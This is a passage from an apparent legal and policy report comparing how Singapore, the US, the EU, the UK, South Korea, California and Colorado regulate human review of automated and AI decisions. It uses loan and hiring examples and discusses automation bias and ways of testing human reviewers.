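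Severity largely determines the approach in both cases. PDPC assigns no approach to either high-severity cell, so businesses have to judge for themselves how to handle a harm that is severe but unlikely. Computer Weekly reported that Singapore's DBS Bank considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and put a human over the loop, giving the model some freedom to decide about transactions. A company can also use different approaches for different tasks. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop when its AI interprets rules, because a mistake could put a client in breach of them. It uses a human over the loop for tuning the model, since clients differ on whether they prefer false alarms or missed problems.

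A business that uses the matrix grades the harm from a wrong decision, but it doesn't have to consider whether a human reviewer would make wrong decisions less common. A bank following the matrix would put the loan officer from the earlier calculation in the loop, even though that officer's reviews increased the number of errors.

The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide written with the Singaporean authorities, includes the missing question. It recommends a human in the loop where human judgement can significantly improve the decision, as with bids for commodities worth millions of dollars, or where the decision needs a subjective judgement. A bank could use the matrix to identify the decisions in which errors matter most, and the companion's test to check whether its present reviewers improve those decisions. If they do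 not, the bank has a reason to give them better information or more time before it relies on them.

The companion also accepts a human out of the loop where nobody could practically review every recommendation. Its examples are forecasting spare parts for an airline and restocking shops daily, which involve thousands or millions of tiny decisions. The argument is weaker for the recruiter with 570 unread applications. Reading them all would take 47.5 hours, which is expensive but possible, and a rejected applicant has more at stake than a shop that runs short of stock.

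### Singapore: checkpoints for AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a person who had to approve each of them would save little time by using it. In January 2026, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore proposed human approval at chosen checkpoints. The authority suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
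- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

This is much more exact than Japan's "appropriate time", and it gives even the sales agent in the Japanese appendix a checkpoint, because IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible. If that agent writes 300 personalised emails a day and an employee spends one minute on each, approving them takes five hours. The employee will probably start approving emails without reading them. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get too many requests, so the company would do better to require approval only for some emails, perhaps those that quote a price.

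In defining automation bias, IMDA adds that people over-trust a system especially when it has performed reliably before. It considers the bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable. Its first measure is to keep requests for approval short and clear, with context but without pages of raw logs. The person can approve or reject a simple action, but IMDA suggests that editing a complicated plan before the agent starts may be more productive. Unlike approving or rejecting a plan, editing it requires the person to engage with its contents.

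IMDA also asks companies to train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works. Automated monitoring should run alongside the reviewers and alert them to unusual events, partly because people cannot continuously watch every agent when a company has many.

The January version does not specify what an auditor should measure. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, and according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new guidance on automation bias includes monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. Response times can reveal the worst cases, such as an employee who approves a twelve-step plan in three seconds without reading it. A two-minute response doesn't show that the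 employee read the plan, because they may have been on the phone. Override rates are also a limited measure because, as described earlier, two reviewers with the same rate can differ greatly in how often they are right. A company would learn more by having a second person check a sample of approvals for mistakes.

According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the update also covers the risk that employees will lose skills and basic operational knowledge if agents take over entry-level tasks. If that happened, the people reviewing this work in ten years would never have done it themselves.

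### The United States and the OECD

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", it asks organisations to have policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI and overseeing it. Under "map", it asks them to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight.

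NIST does not tell businesses which decisions need a person. It recognises arrangements from fully autonomous to fully manual, so a bank could follow both requests by recording that its model refuses loans alone while a manager checks the monthly figures. The framework is still useful because the bank has to write down who is responsible for what. If the officer believes that the model's supplier checks for errors and the supplier believes that the officer does, the written roles should reveal the misunderstanding.

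In the framework's online playbook, NIST suggests standards of proficiency and training for the people who operate and oversee AI systems, under the "govern" function. Under "map", it suggests that organisations evaluate whether their oversight practices are valid and reliable, and test them again after major changes. A bank that did this properly would find out how many errors its officers catch and how many they introduce.

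NIST distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human cognitive bias, which includes how people perceive and use information from an AI system. It warns that in some tasks AI can amplify human biases, so that people and AI together make more biased decisions than either would alone. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, an add-on to the framework, NIST lists both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion. The passages on reviewers in the Australian, New Zealand and Singaporean texts contain no warning about algorithm aversion.

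NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an earlier revision to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This is relevant to human oversight because NIST placed its request for defined oversight roles under a heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could keep the request under a different heading, since it concerns who does what. Australia's October 2025 guidance still uses version 1.0 of the framework as one of its main reference points.

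The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published due diligence guidance on AI in February 2026. The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean a cycle in which a company looks for harm connected with its business, prevents or reduces it, tracks whether its measures worked, reports on them and helps to put right the harm it caused. Under this approach, human review is one possible measure, and the company should check whether it works, as it would any other measure. The approach also covers harm that a company contributes to through its suppliers and customers, which matters for a bank that buys its model from another company.

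### How precise the texts are

All of these authorities let the amount of human involvement vary with the risk, and none of them creates a legal duty to have a reviewer. They differ in what they pin down:

| Text | When a person should act | What the reviewer needs | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2025 | Suggests mandatory review for high-stakes decisions | Defined competence and authority, resources, training | Not named; "overreliance" mentioned elsewhere |
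| New Zealand, 2025 | Always, in some form, for big decisions | Subject knowledge, awareness of bias | Named and defined, with tips |
| Singapore, 2020 | Depends on probability and severity of harm | Enough information from the AI, training | Not part of the method for choosing |
| Singapore, 2026 (agents) | At checkpoints, such as irreversible actions | Clear requests, training in common failures | Named and defined, with audits |
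| United States, 2023 | Left to the organisation | Defined role, proficiency | Under human cognitive bias; named in the 2024 profile |

The authorities are most precise about when a person should intervene and least precise about the reviewer's working conditions. None of them gives a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per day or an error rate above which a business should stop relying on its reviewers. A single figure for all businesses would make little sense, since a loan file takes longer to read than a request to open a database, but a bank could set its own figures. The guidance seldom suggests this. An officer with the right training, full authority and a clear screen would meet most of the criteria in the table even with 200 files to approve in a morning.

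## European Union law on automated decisions and human oversight

Two European Union (EU) laws regulate human involvement in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts some decisions that companies make without human involvement. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires people to oversee AI systems in sensitive uses such as lending and hiring, but those duties do not apply until December 2027. Unlike the voluntary guidance, both laws carry fines. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's rule on automated decisions is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the AI Act's oversight duties, the maximum is usually €15 million or 3%.

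### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the woman in the loan example had applied to a bank in the EU, and nobody there had really judged her case, Article 22 would have covered the refusal.

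According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. An automated decision must be more than convenient to count as necessary. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 give the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications, who may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without automated sifting. The company with 600 applicants would struggle to make that argument, since one recruiter could read the neglected files in little more than a working week. Consent is also hard to rely on, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who has to agree to automation to be considered at all has little choice.

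A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch data protection regulator's draft guidelines on explanations link these rights to an account of how the company reached the decision. For example, an applicant refused by a bank could contest the decision much more effectively if she learned that the model had counted one hospital bill as regular spending than if the bank told her only that her score was too low.

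These rights apply only if the decision was solely automated. If an officer weighed the woman's application properly and refused it, Article 22 would not give her a second review, even if the officer judged badly. Companies therefore have a reason to claim that a person was involved, because Article 22 would then not require them to meet one of the three exceptions or provide an appeals process. Under the authorities' guidelines, quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". It also cannot avoid Article 22 just by buying scores from someone else, since the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

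### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, but leave companies to work out what that means for their own staff. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to make the requirement more concrete. It consulted on draft guidance in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July.

The final guidance covers the same four themes as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. It calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledges that the guidance does not settle when an outcome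 counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. A company could therefore follow all the advice on reviewers and still be unsure whether Article 22 applies to it.

The draft explains why a reviewer may need more information than the algorithm had. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to consider such facts. A loan officer who can see only the model's inputs and score, for example, could not consider them.

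Reviewers may also doubt their own judgement because the algorithm's output looks more exact. The draft describes a recruiter who concludes from an interview that an applicant lacks leadership qualities. The algorithm has given the same applicant a 9 for leadership, based on the cover letter's writing style. The recruiter's impression is harder to explain than a number, although it comes from meeting the applicant.

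The regulator's suggestions for avoiding this are mostly about what reviewers see and when. Reviewers could decide some cases before the algorithm gives its output, so that the organisation can compare their decisions with the algorithm's. A fraud score could appear in a neutral colour, because red may suggest that someone has already committed fraud. An organisation could also add randomly chosen people to the cases that an algorithm selects for investigation, so that reviewers cannot assume there is something wrong with every file. Similarly, a bank could give its officers some applications that its model had marked for approval, without labelling them as such. The officers might then find problems that the model had missed, such as a forged payslip.

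The regulator does not set a minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision. It asks organisations to check how long their reviewers take and whether they have daily targets.

The draft's example on authority is Poland's public employment services, where an algorithm sorted jobseekers into categories. Staff could correct the result, but were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. The Dutch regulator wants organisations to keep records and check the quality of human review, but accepts that monitoring can discourage people from challenging an algorithm. A bank that examined only its officers' overrides would probably discourage them in the same way. It should also examine the recommendations officers accepted,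 so that agreeing with the model is no safer for them than disagreeing.

Reviewers with the time and power to change a result can still use that power for the wrong purpose if they are told to favour the insurer. In another of the draft's examples, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

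The regulator has also applied these ideas to automated selection, where an algorithm picks out people for a closer look. In advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select people by risk without a specific law, provided they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. It later urged the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools by 1 December 2025. The Belastingdienst's response listed the regulator's concerns, including that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did.

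The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A bank that claims its officers decide each case should therefore be able to prove it, and a procedure manual would be weak evidence if the officers approve each file in ten seconds.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act works more like a product safety law. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used to recruit people or assess their creditworthiness, but not those used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

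Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. For the loan officer, the list might work like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and notices when its refusals suddenly double |
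| Remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output (automation bias) | Keeps in mind that a recommendation to refuse may affect how they read the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of default |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approves the woman's loan after reading the hospital bill |
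| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halts all automatic refusals after a faulty update |

If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act bars anyone from acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Article 14 does not require a second reviewer for other uses, such as refusing a loan, which can also do serious harm.

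The GDPR and the AI Act give people different roles. According to Baum and Laux, Article 22 of the GDPR is widely read as calling for a person in the loop. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a person on the loop, who is prepared and able to intervene. Suppose a bank's system sends refusals at five o'clock unless an officer stops them. An attentive officer might provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. But if the officer never looked at an applicant's file, her refusal was still solely automated under Article 22, and the bank needs one of that article's three exceptions.

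Conversely, if an officer reads and decides every application, those decisions fall outside Article 22. But the officer may still be unable to notice that the model has started to refuse more self-employed people across all branches, the kind of anomaly Article 14 covers. Once both laws apply, the bank will have to arrange for both the review of individual applications and the monitoring of the model, whether or not one person does both.

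### Providers design, deployers staff

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how the system operates.

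The provider decides what the screen shows and when, but only the bank can reduce the number of files the officer has to read in a morning, or tell the officer that overruling the model will not count against them.

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, describes the division of duties as uneven and concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context matters for the loan officer because the bank could set a target of 200 files a morning even if the provider supplied a clear screen and good training materials. The bank's duty to provide "support" might cover workload, but Article 26 does not mention it and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

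Providers may have trouble understanding their own products well enough to explain them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and development teams on questions that a provider should answer about a hiring tool. The tool they considered reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, and is built on another company's general-purpose model. The tool's provider must meet the high-risk requirements, but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer that buys the tool has even less information. Even a well-trained recruiter cannot properly understand the model's limits if nobody can explain how it treats gaps in a career.

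### Dates, standards and guidelines

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses outside regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26.

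A bank using a scoring model in December 2026 therefore has no duty under the AI Act to appoint an overseer. It must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the amendments changed only slightly, according to the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026). The duty is general, but the bank could use the training to teach officers about automation bias.

The July regulation did not change Article 22, because it amended only the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package in November 2025. Its proposal would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. If that became law, the company with 600 applicants would not be denied the exception merely because a recruiter had time to read the files.

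The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly to allow time for technical standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 for standards on several subjects, including human oversight, and these were still pending in July 2026. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, providers who follow the standard will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard could therefore settle what counts as effective oversight in practice, at least for providers, but it is unlikely to settle how many files an officer can handle at a bank that only uses a model.

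Article 96 of the Act also obliges the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the provider's duty in Article 14 but not the deployer's in Article 26. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the amendments added guidance to limit the compliance burden on companies whose AI comes under product safety laws. This would help the maker of a medical device more than a lender. Punzi and colleagues say the Act itself offers providers "limited operational guidance".

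### Awareness of the bias, or resistance to it

Suppose a provider puts a notice on every screen warning officers that they may trust the model too much. The officers read it and pass a quiz about automation bias, then accept 90 of the next 100 wrong recommendations. It is unclear whether the provider has complied with Article 14.

On a narrow reading, it has. The overseer must be able "to remain aware" of a "possible tendency", and these officers are aware of it. The legislators could have required providers to prevent or reduce the bias, as Japan's ministries ask businesses to do, but they required only that providers enable awareness. There is a practical case for this, since a provider doesn't hire the officers or decide how they spend their day. Even awareness is hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that the notice was on the screen but not whether an officer had it in mind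 while reading the woman's file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also examines this difficulty.

A broader reading starts from the main requirement of Article 14, that people can oversee the system effectively. The article lists awareness of automation bias because it is supposed to help them do that. If officers know about the bias and still miss 90 errors out of 100, that knowledge has not made their oversight effective. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems and address risks from foreseeable misuse, and a busy officer's reliance on a recommendation is easy to foresee. On this reading, a provider should be able to show that people like the eventual users notice wrong outputs, and should change the design if they do not.

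The broader reading fits Article 14 as a whole better, because the narrow one would let a provider meet a requirement for effective oversight with a notice that had no effect. Even on the broader reading, the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that officers must catch in the provider's tests, and a good test result would not guarantee a good result at the bank. Officers might catch 70 out of 100 errors in a test that gives them ten minutes per file, but far fewer if the bank gives them one minute. Article 26 would require the bank to use competent, trained people with authority and support, but it does not expressly require the bank to measure how many errors they catch.

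In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the lawyer and researcher Levitina (2024) makes the related criticism that both laws fall short on the qualitative side of human oversight. The GDPR may still give a company a more immediate reason to collect evidence. A bank that relies on its officers to keep its decisions outside Article 22 must already be able to show that the officers really decide. *Meaningful Human Intervention* also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. That duty covers what reviewers do with the output as well as what they know about automation bias.

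### Testing the reviewers

The EDPS has described how an organisation could collect such evidence. Its 2025 paper on human oversight offers no legal interpretation, and its 2026 checklist is for self-assessment rather than a test of compliance. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act.

The 2025 paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to reduce the risks to the people affected. The last condition has no clear equivalent in Article 26. An officer who earns a bonus for clearing files quickly could be competent, trained and authorised, and still have little interest in finding the model's mistakes. The EDPS advises organisations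 whose reviewers rely heavily on recommendations to presume the process is automated and to arrange oversight as if the system were acting on its own.

The checklist suggests periodically testing reviewers without the system to find out what they do in practice. The results could show automation bias directly. If officers working alone correctly approve an application, but a comparable group refuses it after seeing the model's wrong recommendation, the recommendation probably changed the result. The tests would also reveal officers who can no longer judge an application unaided.

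Another method is for the organisation to plant misleading data or outputs and check whether the reviewer notices, which the Dutch draft calls "mystery shopping". The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they caught them. These tests are meant to maintain attention as well as measure it, because people who almost never see a fault tend to stop looking.

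A bank could plant 40 wrong recommendations among 2,000 files. If its officers caught 16, their catch rate would be 40%, the same as the officer's in the earlier calculation. But an officer who overruled every recommendation would catch all 40, so the bank also has to find out how many correct recommendations its officers overrule, perhaps by having a second person judge a sample of files without seeing the first decision. The EDPS includes error detection and override frequency among the measures in its checklist, but it also asks institutions to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which should reveal these mistaken overrides.

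For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS suggests that more than one person review the case independently. Two officers are less likely to make the same mistake if they work in parallel, without knowing each other's view, than if the second sees what the first has decided. The checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift, although the EDPS leaves the number to each institution. The Australian, New Zealand, Singaporean and American texts include no such maximum.

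Checking a sample of past decisions costs less. The checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. If the bank made 1,000 decisions and 10 contained unusual errors, a random 10% sample would include one of those 10 on average, and might well include none. The EDPS also warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no immediate way to get a remedy. Sampling can show the bank how well its officers work, but it does not make the 900 decisions outside the sample human decisions under Article 22.

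An officer who misses a planted error might send a wrong refusal to a real applicant. The EDPS recommends these exercises only where they can run without affecting individuals or harming the reviewers' performance. The bank could use invented applicants, provided officers could not tell their files from real ones.

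## Law in the United Kingdom, South Korea and US states, and a comparison

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with rules that let companies automate more decisions about people. South Korea, California and Colorado also have binding rules. In several of these places, a company's duties depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision, and therefore on how involvement is defined.

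### The UK allows more automation

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Before then, a British bank needed one of Article 22's three exceptions to refuse a loan automatically. It no longer needs one for most decisions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, but this can be its "legitimate interests", meaning its own reasons weighed against the effect on the applicant.

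In return, the bank must provide four safeguards whenever it makes a significant decision about an applicant without meaningful human involvement. It must give her information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Refusing a loan counts as significant, as it did under the old Article 22.

The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes the change as a move from prohibition to safeguards. While Parliament was considering the bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved.

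Both descriptions are fair. The applicant can no longer insist that a person decide first, but she can ask for a person to decide again. This matters because many people never ask. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 applicants and 10 of them request a review. Even if the reviewers correct all 10, 90 wrong refusals stand. An officer who caught 40% of the errors before the refusal letters went out would have corrected 40, but might also have overturned some correct decisions.

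### What "meaningful" means in the Act

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour or characteristics).

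The ICO says that profiling is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge. A loan officer can quickly check an income figure against a payslip, but has much less to check in a score that combines three years of spending habits. A bank that relies on such a score therefore has more to prove about the officer's part in the decision.

The Secretary of State may also make regulations stating that a certain arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, if Parliament approves them. A minister could use this power to rule out reviews that last a few seconds, or to accept a fairly limited form of review as sufficient.

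The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no one an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who could have intervened but never opened the file would probably satisfy that test, but would not satisfy the test for a bank, which requires the involvement itself to be meaningful.

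### Where stricter limits remain

The UK kept tighter rules for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. A company may base a significant automated decision on such data, even partly, in only two situations:

- The person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest in the processing.

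The bank in the loan example could run into this limit by accident if its model uses the hospital bill as evidence about the woman's health, because the refusal would then rest partly on health data. Her consent to the use of the bill alone would not be enough, because she must have consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. A personal loan would also be unlikely to meet the public interest condition. The bank could keep such information out of the model or have an officer actually make the decision.

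Companies also may not rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" to make significant automated decisions. The law approves such purposes in advance as being in the public interest, so a company that relies on one does not have to weigh the effect on the individual. Without the restriction, a company could skip both that assessment and the human decision.

### What the ICO's draft asks of reviewers

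The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 fills in much of what the Act leaves open. It sets the five criteria for meaningful involvement and tells companies to record how the person took part. A log showing only that someone clicked "confirm" would be a poor record, because it doesn't show what they considered.

A company has to identify the decision before it can assess a reviewer. The ICO treats some automated outcomes as human decisions that a machine carries out. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, a person made that decision. But if a lettings platform's system weighs someone's rental history and behaviour before blocking a lease, the system made the decision. By the same reasoning, a person decides when a bank's system applies a rule against lending to anyone under 18, but the system decides when it rejects applicants by credit score, even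 though a manager chose the pass mark.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises companies to consider the decision, its effect and the human involvement together, because a mistake about one leads to mistakes about the others. At the company with 600 job applicants, the ranking was the significant decision for the 570 people who never got an interview, and no one had looked at their files. The company might overlook this if it regarded its final choice of whom to hire as the only decision, because a recruiter was fully involved in that choice.

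If an applicant asks for human intervention after an automated refusal, the reviewer must meet much the same standards as someone involved before the decision. The ICO adds that the reviewer should have all the data and original facts the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant. The woman could send a letter showing that the hospital bill was a single payment, and the officer would have to take it into account, which a reviewer who saw only the score could not do.

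She can make this case only if she knows what went wrong. The ICO therefore wants companies to explain the individual decision rather than repeat their privacy notice. For a loan, that might mean telling her which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system found. The company must respond to her challenge within one month, or three if it is complex. Three months may be too long for someone who needs a car to start a job.

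The ICO also asks companies to analyse the outcomes of these reviews. If reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may have a fault. If a bank's reviewers uphold every refusal, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may be deferring to it, and the outcomes alone don't show which.

The draft's chapters on definitions, scope and safeguards do not mention automation bias by name. Under the draft, reviewers should understand the system's limitations and risks, including bias and discrimination, but this most naturally refers to faults in the system. The ICO was more direct in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), it wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions might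 count as solely automated.

Agreement alone would be weak evidence of that, because even a perfect reviewer would usually agree with a good model. The 2019 position sensibly combined routine agreement with a lack of proof that the reviewer had done any work.

In October 2026 the regulator extended its approach to AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that companies must look at the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. Suppose one agent collects a loan applicant's documents, another estimates her income, a third scores her and a fourth sends the refusal. An officer who confirms only the income estimate has not decided whether she gets the loan.

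### The guidance is still a draft

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had not published a final version by early December. It had earlier planned to finish in the summer, but the timetable in the ICO's *Technology* gives "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), the new Information Commission took over as regulator on 30 September, although it still uses the initials ICO.

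Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) says the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, which gives it more legal weight than the guidance. Until the code takes effect, a British bank is bound by an Act that leaves a key term undefined, and the draft guidance shows how the regulator is likely to interpret it.

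### South Korea has two separate rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires businesses that provide such AI, or products and services that use it, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. They must also manage risks, protect users, keep documents, and be able to explain results as far as technically feasible.

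The Act does not require a person to approve each decision. A lender could let its model send most answers without human approval, while a team monitors the model and can stop it. In the terms used for the EU, this is closer to human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop oversight.

The Act distinguishes these businesses from "users", who receive AI products or services. An employer that buys a ranking tool for its own hiring may therefore be a user with no duty under Article 34 to supervise the tool, although the tool's supplier would have one. In the EU, such an employer will have duties as a deployer.

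The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a business and order it to correct a breach. Disobeying the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would matter less to a large bank than the order itself. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

Separately, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has, since March 2024, allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and to ask for an explanation. Unless it has a justifiable reason not to, the company must then stop applying the decision, have a person process the case again, or give the explanation.

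South Korea's right to refuse does not apply if the company made the decision on the basis of consent, a legal provision or a contract, though the person keeps the right to an explanation. In the EU, by contrast, a company that relies on consent or a contract must offer human intervention. A South Korean job applicant who ticked a consent box could find out why the AI rejected her but could not insist that a person reconsider.

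### California tests the reviewer, and Colorado the technology's influence

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. Many of these duties won't apply to banks, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The job applicants are therefore a better example here than the woman who wanted a loan.

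The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

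A recruiter who only reads scores fails this test, because an applicant's form and references are also relevant. The test is more exact than the wording of the UK Act, but it has some of the same gaps as the guidance elsewhere. It sets no minimum review time and does not mention automation bias. A recruiter who knew what a score meant and had full authority could glance at the application and then follow the score, and a regulator would have to argue that the glance was not analysis.

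If the rules apply, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. It can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must understand the output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision.

Under another exception, employers need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if they use the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant in 412th place could then learn how the company used the ranking, but could not demand that a person read her file.

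Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

As passed, the new Colorado law covers technology that materially influences an important decision about someone, such as one on employment or lending. After an adverse result, the person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, which the business must provide to the extent "commercially reasonable". That phrase is open to dispute. Few companies could call it unreasonable to spend five minutes rereading one rejected application, but more might if all 570 rejected applicants asked. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

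### How a test for involvement can encourage nominal review

If the company with 600 applicants operates in the UK and admits that its AI rejected 570 of them without human involvement, it must give all 570 the four safeguards. It has to explain each decision and have someone ready to reopen the files. If a recruiter first spends 47.5 hours meaningfully reviewing the 570 files, those duties do not apply.

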